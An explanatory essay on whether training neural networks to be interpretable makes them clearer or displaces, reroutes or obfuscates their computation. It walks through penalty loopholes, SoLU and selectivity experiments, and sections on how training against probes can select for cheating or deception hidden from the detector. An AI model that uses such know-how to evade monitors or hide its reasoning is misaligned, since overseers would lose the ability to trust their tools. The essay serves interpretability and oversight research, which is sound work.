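# Does training a model to be interpretable change what it hides?

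## What would it mean for training to make a model hide something?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody decides what any single weight is for. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network represents and how it gets from an input to an output. Most of this work starts after training. Some developers want to start earlier, so they penalise a network during training for having tangled internals, or reward it according to what an interpretability tool detects inside it. In the essay *Intentional Design*, the interpretability company Goodfire says its goal is to use such tools to steer training.

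If training a network to be interpretable works, people can check it. But training improves whatever quantity the developer measures, which is never quite the same as clarity. A network can score better because its whole computation has become easier to follow, or because part of the computation now happens where nobody is measuring.

### Inside a small language model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the internals of a very small transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Like larger language models, this one receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token.

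For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. A neuron produces one of these numbers. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the results, and in this model it outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, transforms the information at each token separately. The model Bricken and colleagues studied has one layer and 512 neurons.

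Both parts of a layer add their results to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the initial encoding of the token and the other terms are what each block has added. The sum has a consequence for everything that follows. Since all components write to the same stream, information that disappears from one of them can still reach the output through another.

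Text in Arabic script makes up 0.13% of this model's training tokens, and no neuron responds specifically to it. Bricken and colleagues checked the twenty text samples that activated each neuron most strongly and found Arabic for just one neuron, in a single sample. The neuron whose activity follows Arabic most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Another responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean. Neurons like these, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a plain-language summary of the same work, points out that researchers can record every neuron and silence or stimulate any of them, yet individual neurons still show no consistent relationship to behaviour.

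The model represents Arabic script as a direction in its activations, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, 27 of them with a coefficient of at least 0.1. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction like this one. The usual explanation for spreading a feature across many neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Sharing does little harm when features rarely occur together, and a passage in Arabic is seldom also in Korean. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, can appear even in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

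To find the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network, trained on recorded activations, which rewrites each list of activations x as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Here each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current token (zero for most features), and b is a constant. Their main dictionary had 4,096 entries for 512 neurons. One entry was active mostly on Arabic script. Arabic made up 81% of the tokens that activated it and 98% of the tokens that activated it strongly.

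The model could still contain the feature without using it. The standard test is ablation: switching a component off, or fixing it at its average value, and seeing what changes. In one Arabic passage, setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token and slightly better at predicting the full stop. This is fairly direct evidence that the model uses the feature.

A researcher who already knows what to look for can use a simpler tool, a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples, here Arabic and non-Arabic text, to read one property from the activations. Probes often beat sparse autoencoders at detecting a known concept, according to Barez and colleagues, but they cannot discover a feature that nobody thought to label. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and ablation can test whether the model relies on it.

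### Adding a second goal to training

Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. The procedure, gradient descent, calculates for every weight which small change would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats. A developer who wants something besides good performance adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty can be any quantity we can compute from the network. The constant λ (lambda) sets how much task performance to trade for a given reduction in the penalty.

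*Weight Decay*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a model that combines readings from two thermometers hanging side by side. It could weight them 1 and 1, or 501 and −499. Both versions make the same prediction when the thermometers agree, but the second magnifies every tiny disagreement, and training without a penalty may produce it by fitting noise in a small data set. Suppose we add a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for the first version and 500,002 for the second, so even a very small λ makes training favour the first. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. As λ grows without limit, all the weights shrink to zero and the model ignores both thermometers.

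An interpretability penalty has the same form, with some measure of how tangled the internals are in place of the squared weights. When λ is low, training will accept a tangled network for a slight gain in accuracy. Raising λ reduces the measured tangling at the expense of task performance. Developers can also build a hard constraint into the architecture, for instance by forcing most weights to be exactly zero. There is then no λ to tune, but a stricter constraint can still reduce performance, much as a higher λ does.

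λ trades the *measure* against performance, though, and measures have loopholes. In the same textbook chapter, re-expressing an input in millimetres instead of metres divides its weight by 1,000 and its share of the penalty by a million, without changing the predictions. Sparse autoencoders have a similar loophole. Their training penalises the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder can shrink all the strengths and lengthen the dictionary directions to compensate. This lowers the penalty without changing the output or the number of active features. Developers close this loophole by fixing the length of every direction, which they can do because they know about it.

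### Shaping the internals, or scoring what a tool reads

Interpretability enters training in two rather different ways, and the risks differ too.

A developer can shape the network's internal structure without targeting any particular thought or behaviour. Penalties for sparsity reduce the number of active neurons or of connections, and they treat a neuron for Arabic the same way as a neuron for deception. Penalties for modularity limit how much one part of the network depends on another. Penalties for locality favour short connections between neurons, which are given positions in an imagined space.

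A developer can also choose some content, such as signs of deception, and score the model on what a tool detects about that content in the model's activations. The researcher Steven Byrnes calls this interpretability-in-the-loop training in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). The tool could be a probe or, in principle, a team of people who pause the model at every step and spend a week judging how much its activations look like scheming. The definition requires only that the tool convert activations into a number and that the number affect training.

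How a probe's reading is used in training may matter a good deal. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separates two cases in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). If the reading is part of the loss, gradient descent works backwards through the probe to calculate which changes to the weights would lower the reading. Some of those changes remove the bad behaviour, while others only break the probe, so that it no longer detects the behaviour. The reading can instead be part of the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things out and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Training then uses the score but does not work backwards through the probe. Nanda says he does not know how much harder a probe is to break in that case.

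If a sparsity penalty fails, the network is about as opaque as an ordinary one, but its score makes it look more interpretable than it is. If training against a probe fails, the developer may also lose the use of the probe, because its readings no longer mean what they did. Many researchers therefore want to keep at least one held-out interpretability tool, which is not used in training and so can test the result. Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on interpretability tools at all.

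### Four things that can happen

Suppose a developer retrains the small model with a penalty on polysemantic neurons, and afterwards one neuron responds only to Arabic script. The network may really have become clearer. In that case, the model relies on that neuron to handle Arabic, and ablating it would ruin the model's Arabic without affecting its English.

It could also be displacement, where the computation moves to a part or form of the network that the penalty does not cover. The neuron is clean, but some of the processing of Arabic now happens in the attention block, or in activations too faint for the penalty to register. Something close to this happened with SoLU, an early design described by Barez and colleagues that suppressed all but the strongest neurons in a layer. Many of the suppressed neurons remained polysemantic, and a later step in the network could amplify their signals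 again.

A computation can also be hidden by redundancy, which means that more than one component can perform it. If another component can do what the Arabic neuron does, ablating the neuron changes little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it is unimportant. Worse, a developer could delete the neuron and believe that the model has lost the ability.

The last possibility, obfuscation, requires a behaviour that somebody wants to stop. Suppose a developer wants the model to stop writing Arabic, so they train a probe to detect Arabic script and penalise the model for high probe readings. The model has learned obfuscation if the readings drop to zero while it continues to write Arabic.

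Arabic is an unusually easy case because anyone can see whether the output contains it. When the behaviour is less visible, the four outcomes can be very hard to tell apart. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports on language models trained with toxicity probes. Fresh probes, trained on the new activations after the model's training had ended, could still detect toxicity with high accuracy, which is good news for monitoring. But for the models trained on preferences between answers, the experiments could not determine whether the toxic reasoning had gone or whether the models still represented toxicity while producing polite text.

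### Concealment without a concealer

Of these outcomes, only obfuscation looks like hiding in the everyday sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a well-known warning about it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in 2022, before most of the experiments existed. He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He summarized this as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

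Training can make a model hide cheating from a detector even if the model never represents the detector or intends to fool it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns 1 point for a program that passes its tests and loses 1 point whenever a probe for cheating fires. Honest attempts pass 60% of the time, so they earn 0.6 on average. Cheating earns 0 if the probe catches it and 1 if the probe misses it. If one attempt in a thousand happens to cheat undetected, reinforcement learning will tend to make such attempts more common, because they have the highest average score.

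Byrnes later conceded a version of this point. He had argued that a system with separate machinery for beliefs and desires could learn from an interpretability tool without undermining it, as long as the reward never directly changed the beliefs the tool was reading. In a correction dated February 2026, he added that if such a system happens upon a deceptive plan that the tool doesn't detect, the reward will still make that plan more frequent. The system may even reach such a plan in stages, if a half-evasive plan gets slightly more reward than an obvious one. He still considers the design less hopeless than ordinary training of a language model against a probe, because the reward cannot directly create an evasive plan that isn't already there.

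Yudkowsky's "partly" doesn't specify the proportions, but the invented numbers suggest what they depend on. If honest attempts passed every time, honesty would also earn 1 point, and undetected cheating would have no advantage. Nanda makes the same point more generally. Gradient descent usually takes the path of least resistance, so the tool has to be very robust if a model can do well only by defeating it, but if the model can also learn an acceptable way to do well, the tool only has to be harder to defeat than that alternative is to learn.

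## How can a model satisfy an interpretability penalty without becoming clearer?

Many settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function. They all have the same task loss, so if training includes a penalty, only the penalty distinguishes them, and the setting with the lowest penalty may not be the easiest for people to understand. At least four changes can lower a penalty or a probe's reading while leaving the function the same: rescaling a signal, rotating it, rerouting it, or dividing it among copies. The examples below use invented numbers and networks with a few weights so that all the arithmetic is visible.

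### Rescaling

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a, then by a later weight u, so its output is u·a·x. A developer penalises |a|, the size of a. With a = 1 and u = 1, the output is x and the penalty is 1. With a = 0.01 and u = 100, the penalty falls to 0.01, but the network still outputs x and computes it in the same way.

To shrink a signal and scale it back up later, a model needs a later weight that escapes the penalty and a signal that keeps its shape when it shrinks. Signals keep their shape in Bricken and colleagues' small language model, because halving a neuron's input halves its output. Normalisation removes the need for a later weight to compensate, because it brings activations to a standard size whatever size they had before. The layer normalisation in SoLU models could amplify suppressed signals for much the same reason. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight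 Normalization* (2017) points out that, with normalisation, a squared penalty makes the weights smaller but does not make the function any simpler.

The obvious fix is to penalise u as well. The sum of squares is then 2 for the first version and about 10,000 for the second. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show that when the product of two weights is fixed, the squared penalty is lowest if both have the same size. But a deeper network can still limit the penalty by spreading an increase in scale across its layers. Suppose four weights of 1 sit in a chain, and the output must become 16 times larger. Changing one weight to 16 raises the squared penalty from 4 to 259, while doubling all four raises it only to 16. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) argues that this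 sharing of scale between layers makes squared penalties ineffective in deep networks.

Training may also stop well short of the extreme version. When u is 100, a small change in a has a large effect on the output, so plain gradient descent overshoots unless its steps are very small. With a squared-error task loss and x = 1, the largest stable step size is 1 for the first version and 0.0002 for the second. This limits how far training can reduce the penalty by increasing u, but a step size of 0.01 still allows u to reach about 14, which cuts the penalty fourteenfold.

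Sparse autoencoders with fixed-length dictionary directions avoid this loophole, but their penalty can make them reconstruct signals too faintly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of an autoencoder with a single feature and a penalty weight of λ = 1, which reconstructs a signal of 1 as 1/2. It could reconstruct the signal perfectly, but the fainter version has a lower sum of reconstruction error and penalty.

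### Rotation

Suppose one activation tracks Arabic script and a second tracks academic citations. A token with an Arabic signal of 2 and a citation signal of 1 has activations (2, 1). Rotating the pair by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2). If the next layer reverses the rotation before using the pair, the model's output does not change. But a fixed probe that reads the first number gets the citation signal with its sign reversed, while a new probe trained on the rotated activations would find the Arabic signal in the second number.

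If a nonlinear step between the two turns replaces negative numbers with zero, it changes (−1, 2) to (0, 2). Turning that back gives (2, 0), which keeps the Arabic signal but loses the citation signal. Swapping the two neurons would have been harmless, because the nonlinear step treats every neuron alike. But most rotations mix neurons, so a later layer can undo an arbitrary rotation only if all the steps in between are linear.

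Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, took an image classifier with 92% accuracy and applied a random rotation to one layer just before its nonlinear step. They froze that layer, retrained the later ones, and repeated the procedure on the next layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as far as it would have if the frozen layers had contained random weights. But randomly rotating whole layers is a harsh test, and a smaller change found by training might do less harm.

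Transformers are more exposed to rotation because their residual stream is one long linear stretch. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to apply a rotation Q to the stream by adjusting each block's input weights to cancel Q before the nonlinear step and its output weights to apply Q again. According to *ARO* (2026), the function stays exactly the same only if the initial encoding of tokens, all the layers and the final output share the same rotation. Ordinary layer normalisation blocks most rotations because it subtracts the average of the activations and so treats one direction differently from the rest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that freezing the final output weights can also block them.

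Even where a rotation is possible, it changes neither the task loss nor a squared weight penalty, so only a basis-dependent measure, such as a fixed probe, rewards it. The training procedure may also favour particular axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah observed that individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special significance in theory, but do in practice. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

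Representations seem to rotate during ordinary training, at least early on. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, after 3,000 of its 143,000 training steps. The autoencoder captured 91% of the variation in the activations at that checkpoint, but on the finished model it did worse than always guessing the average activation. A single rotation, fitted to the activations, brought it back to 73%. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints in one small model, and the rotation doesn't account for the whole loss. But Pythia was trained without any interpretability tools, so when an old probe or autoencoder fails on a newer version of a model, that alone is weak evidence that the model learned to evade it.

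### Rerouting

Suppose an output is the sum of two parallel paths, p·x + q·x, and the developer penalises only |p|. Changing p from 1 to 0 and q from 0 to 1 reduces the penalty from 1 to 0 but leaves the output unchanged. In a transformer, the two paths might be an MLP and an attention block that write to the same residual stream.

Gradient descent moves computation from the penalised path to the unpenalised one without searching for it. Suppose the input x and the correct output are both 1, the total loss is ½(p + q − 1)² + 0.1·|p|, and training starts at p = 1 and q = 0. The penalty pushes p down with a force of 0.1. As soon as the output, p + q, drops below 1, the task loss pushes p and q up equally. The shortfall settles at 0.05, where the upward push on each weight is half as strong as the downward push on p. From then on, p falls as fast as q rises, and the output stays within 5% of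 its target until q produces all of it.

A model can reroute a computation away from the penalised path only if a second path receives the same information and can do the same computation. If the computation depends on a nonlinear step that only the penalised path contains, rerouting reduces accuracy. Rerouting is also easier if the second path is already active. Suppose each path consists of three weights in series. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, so it is a hundredth as large when all three weights are 0.1 as when they are all 1. If all three are exactly zero, the gradient is also zero, and training never activates the path.

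The timing of a penalty therefore matters. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) studies linear networks with two paths. Temporarily depriving one path of input early in training made the other learn more of the feature, and the effect grew with depth. This suggests that rerouting is easier when a penalty is present from the beginning than when a developer adds it after one path has come to dominate, although depriving a path of input is not the same as penalizing it.

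The size of the training steps also affects how a model divides features between parallel paths. With very small steps, each feature tends to end up in a single path. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, prove that such solutions are sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Sharing a feature equally between two paths of 20 layers reduces the sharpness by almost half. In their experiments, one path took over at first. When the steps were too large for training to settle there, the weights began to oscillate, which moved part of the signal into the other path. This also happened in small nonlinear networks. So a second path may already carry part of a feature before anyone adds an interpretability penalty.

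### Duplication

A network can also keep the signal where it is and divide it among copies. If two neurons carry the same signal, a later neuron can read one of them with a weight of 1 or both with weights of ½. Splitting the weight this way lowers a squared penalty from 1 to ¼ + ¼ = ½, leaves an absolute penalty at 1, and raises a count of nonzero weights from 1 to 2.

Statisticians know the single-layer case well from regression, where two input variables may be nearly identical. The review *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008) reports that strictly convex penalties, such as the squared penalty, tend to give related variables similar weights. The absolute penalty lacks this grouping effect.

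The squared penalty on weights in ordinary training, known as weight decay, does not favor copying a hidden neuron, because each copy needs both incoming and outgoing weights. A single path with weights 1 and 1 has a squared penalty of 2. Two copies that each contribute half the output need weights of about 0.707, since 0.707 × 0.707 ≈ ½, and the four squares also add up to 2.

| Penalty | One layer: a weight of 1 | One layer: two halves | Two weights in series: one path | Two weights in series: two copies |
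|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Count of nonzero weights | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

This pattern arises because, once a path's two weights are equal in size, half the sum of their squares equals the absolute value of their product. A squared penalty on the weights therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on the path's contribution. *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) uses this deliberately, replacing every weight in a network with a product of several factors and applying a squared penalty to the factors. With more than two factors, the penalty comes closer to counting the paths in use, so splitting a path into copies increases it. For example, a path with three weights in series and a contribution of 1 has a penalty of 3, while two copies that split that contribution equally have a total penalty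 of about 3.78.

Copies of a neuron may be common even if together they incur the same penalty as the single neuron. Kobialka and colleagues study how a neuron's job is divided among its copies when one samples weights at random near the lowest-penalty weights that fit the data. For any number of copies, the more inputs the neuron has, the more the division clusters around equal shares. By their formula, two copies of a neuron with 98 inputs would typically each do between 45% and 55% of the work. Gradient descent isn't random sampling, so this result is only suggestive.

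Training also doesn't always find the single path, even when that path has a lower penalty. A penalty that counts nonzero weights has no slope for gradient descent to follow. A penalty on the weights' absolute values does have a slope, but the slope changes abruptly at zero, and the weights tend to oscillate around zero instead of settling there. Kolb and colleagues found that an ordinary absolute-value penalty gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than their factorised version, even after they deleted the smallest weights.

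Dropout favours copies much more clearly. This common technique switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Suppose each neuron has a 50% chance of being off, and the outputs of the rest are doubled to keep the average right. A single neuron that should contribute 1 then contributes either 0 or 2, so the average squared error is 1. If two neurons each supply half of that contribution, their total is 0, 1 or 2, and the average squared error is 0.5. With ten copies sharing the contribution equally, it is 0.1.

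*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) proves that when a linear network with one hidden layer is trained with dropout, the lowest loss requires the paths through all hidden neurons to be equally strong. On average, dropout adds a penalty on the squared strength of each path. Shrinking a neuron's incoming weights and growing its outgoing weights to compensate doesn't reduce the penalty, because a path's strength is the product of the two. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) reports a similar pattern in experiments on nonlinear networks. The incoming weights of hidden neurons tend to condense onto a few shared directions, so groups of neurons respond to nearly the same thing.

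*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) explains the advantage in terms of information. If dropout erases 20% of the neurons in each of ten layers, a code without redundancy retains about 11% of its capacity, while an error-correcting code can carry 80% through all ten. Such a code spreads each input over many neurons, which discourages single-purpose neurons.

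Dropout can improve one measure of tangling while worsening another. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to hold its features if no two shared a neuron, and divides that by the number it has. Dropout lowered this ratio, plausibly because redundant copies of features leave room for fewer distinct ones. A developer who used the ratio as a score would record less superposition, even if each neuron now took part in more features.

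## Does pressure for single-purpose neurons push features out of sight?

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained language models of up to about 50 billion parameters with an activation function meant to stop features from sharing neurons. More neurons looked single-purpose, and the models performed about as well as ordinary ones. But the team also found signs that other features had survived in activations too weak to notice on a quick inspection.

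### Making neurons compete

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron computes its output from its own input alone. The new function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete. If x is the list of their inputs, the list of their outputs is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the inputs into positive shares that add up to 1. Each share is proportional to e raised to the power of the input, so a slightly larger input gets a much larger share. Each neuron then multiplies its input by its share.

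For example, if one of four neurons carries a feature by itself, with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), its share is about 0.95 and the output is (3.79, 0, 0, 0), almost the full signal. If a feature instead uses all four neurons, with inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), the positive inputs each get a share of 0.44 and the negative ones 0.06, so the output is about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). The strongest input is four times as large in the first case as in the second, but the strongest output is nearly nine times as large.

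With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalisation step directly after SoLU, which removed the loss. At every size from one layer to 64, a SoLU model now matched an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times as large. The researchers had added the step to fix possible problems with the scale of the activations, but they came to suspect that it also let features share neurons again.

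### What normalisation restores

Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides the result by its standard deviation. It usually also applies a learned scale and offset, which this example leaves out. The output for the shared feature has an average of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so normalisation turns it back into the original input, (1, −1, 1, −1). The peak of the single-neuron feature falls from 3.79 to 1.73.

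| Feature present | Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Shared | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Both | (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, −0.002, 0.02, −0.002) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

Elhage and colleagues studied the activations before normalisation, where the shared feature is faint. But later layers receive the normalised version, in which the squares of the activations add up to 4 in every row. The recovery is exact only because this list contains two values that appear equally often. A feature that activated all four neurons equally would vanish, because subtracting the average would remove it.

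When the single-neuron feature is also present, the shared feature almost disappears. The gap it produces between the third neuron and its neighbours falls from 2 to about 0.01. This fits the two tiers of features that Elhage and colleagues proposed, in which features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and shared features have a large effect only when no feature with its own neuron is active.

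Normalisation also cancels part of SoLU. The softmax divides all the outputs for a token by the same number, and layer normalisation removes any factor common to the whole list, so a network that used x·eˣ followed by normalisation would compute exactly the same function. This division is another case of the rescaling loophole, here built into the architecture, because it changes the activations researchers see without changing what the model does.

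The function x·eˣ is still steep, and an input of 4 produces about 80 times as much output as an input of 1. The design therefore rewards concentrating a feature in one neuron during training, though it doesn't force this for every feature.

### Rating 660 neurons

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, team members rated neurons without knowing which model each one came from. The sample of 660 included 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, plus 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not SoLU. For each neuron, a rater spent a minute or two on about 20 passages that activated it strongly. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule, such as "phrases about music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

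In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, that is a difference of about five, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the gain was so much smaller. A large model's neurons may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, or SoLU may work less well at that size. The model with normalisation alone scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU itself may account for only part of the improvement.

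Some of the team's findings in SoLU models are more convincing than the ratings. In a one-layer model, one neuron was active on base64, an encoding that makes data look like random letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of more mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words, so its effect matched the inputs that activated it. The team also interpreted many neurons in the early layers of larger models, where it had previously made almost no progress. Three of them represented the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

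The ratings covered only the strongest activations, before normalisation, and both choices favour SoLU. One of the three raters was less willing than the others to ignore weak activations. This rater found a gain from about 20% to about 60%, while the other two found a gain from about 40% to about 60%. We would expect this larger gain whether SoLU had cleaned up the weak activations or only made them fainter.

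Elhage and colleagues now consider the measure a poor guide for designing interpretable architectures. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least when the training itself pushes strong activations to look single-purpose. *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same group a year later, looked at examples from the whole range of activation instead.

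### The "left/right" neuron

One neuron in a SoLU model appeared to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One member of the team took about a thousand examples from across the neuron's range of activation, some measured before normalisation and some after, and sorted them by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak activations, examples unrelated to left or right were much more common after normalisation than before.

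The two-tier theory predicts this. When no neuron is strongly active on a token, normalisation magnifies every activation, including the neuron's small part in some unrelated feature shared across neurons. But the experiment was informal. It covered one neuron, and the person sorting the examples knew which group each example belonged to. The team had the same impression from various other neurons, but didn't count examples for them.

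Elhage and colleagues suspected that the model uses these weak activations, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed shared features and recovered when normalisation could bring them back. They called this circumstantial evidence for superposition, which seems about right, since normalisation may also have helped for the reason they first added it. Ablating only the weak activations after normalisation would test the idea more directly. Researchers could also take a feature that shares neurons in an ordinary model and look for it among the weak activations of a SoLU model. Without such a test, displacement is the best explanation for the SoLU results, but nobody has observed it happening to a particular feature.

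The team still thought SoLU was an improvement, because they understood many more features than before. But they worried that someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation might believe they understood all the features.

### A penalty in the opposite direction

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested for displacement and mostly did not find it. But their penalty had the opposite aim: it trained image classifiers to have *fewer* neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats. Displacement would then mean that the network kept a clean cat signal but spread it over several neurons, so that no individual neuron looked like a cat detector.

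To measure selectivity, they took a neuron's average response to its favourite class and its average response to all the other classes:

selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

A neuron's selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. A neuron whose average response is 3 to cats and 1 to everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Each "neuron" here is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity to the training loss, with a constant that set how strongly to discourage selectivity.

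The networks hardly needed selective neurons to classify images accurately. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, a moderate penalty on selectivity cut the average from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A smaller network trained on an easier set of images could lose nearly all its selectivity with about a 2% drop in accuracy.

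Leavitt and Morcos then tested in two ways whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from individual neurons to combinations of neurons. First, they compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty had caused only such changes, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one about as closely as it resembles another penalised network. In ResNet18, it resembled the ordinary one significantly less at every penalty strength except the smallest. Second, they searched for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. That maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the network had lost selectivity that no linear combination of neurons could recover.

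In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed almost the same at every penalty strength, so the penalty may have done little more than spread selectivity across neurons. This is not very surprising so close to the output, because the network still has to sort images into classes, and the output layer, which the penalty did not cover, must be selective. Neither test could detect selectivity that depended on a nonlinear combination of neurons.

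This penalty mostly removed what it targeted, whereas SoLU seems to have left much behind. One likely reason is that selectivity is a ratio, so halving all of a neuron's responses doesn't change the score. Another is that the networks performed just as well with much less selectivity, so training had little to gain by preserving it in another form. By contrast, SoLU models without normalisation performed like models 30–50% smaller, so restoring shared features helped their performance a lot. If this is right, displacement is more likely when a penalty targets something the network needs.

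Reversing the sign of the penalty, so that it rewards selectivity, brings it closer to SoLU's purpose. When Leavitt and Morcos did this, accuracy fell even at the lowest strength they tried, and a strong reward reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%. But class selectivity is a narrow definition of having one purpose. A neuron that detects wheels has one purpose, but it would score badly because it responds to cars, buses and bicycles. The experiment therefore shows that forcing neurons to specialise in whole classes lowers accuracy, but not that single-purpose neurons do so in general. The two checks for rotation were also done on the networks with reduced selectivity, not on these.

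### Training a model to suit a sparse autoencoder

A developer can also penalise a model whose activations are hard for a sparse autoencoder to describe, without pushing individual neurons towards a single purpose. In one small experiment, researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Alongside it, they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream before and after every layer. The penalty increased when the autoencoders reconstructed the activations badly or needed many active features to do so.

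A model could reduce the reconstruction error just by shrinking all its activations, so the researchers divided the error by the size of the activations. The autoencoders and the model had also adapted to each other during training, so the researchers discarded the original autoencoders afterward and trained new ones on the finished network, for the same reason one would train a fresh probe.

Across ten pairs of models, one with the penalty and one without, the new autoencoders usually worked better on the penalised model. With the same number of active features, replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions harmed its predictions less. The improvement was less reliable in one of the four layers. The penalty did not seem to hurt overall performance, and the penalised models predicted slightly better, perhaps because the penalty discouraged them from memorising such a small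 data set.

The researchers acknowledged that these scores could improve while the model became less interpretable, if it merged several features into one dictionary entry. Suppose two features often occur together, and the model starts to represent them along a single direction. The autoencoder can then still reconstruct the activations well with one active entry instead of two, but that entry no longer has a single meaning. The researchers saw no sign of this when they worked with the new features.

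That is reassuring for a small model, but the problem remains open for larger ones. A new autoencoder misses much the same things as the old one, because it works in the same way and is trained on the same objective. A probe for each of the two features would be a more independent test. The penalty also applied only to the residual stream between layers, so it did not directly push the neurons inside each layer to become easier to understand.

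### Are ordinary neurons already clean?

All of this assumes that ordinary training leaves most neurons tangled. In an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that it mostly doesn't. He helped develop the idea of superposition, and now thinks he and others misread the early evidence for it.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A neuron in this model can have positive or negative activations, and each sign counts as one pole. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. These results differ greatly from those in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where the typical neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

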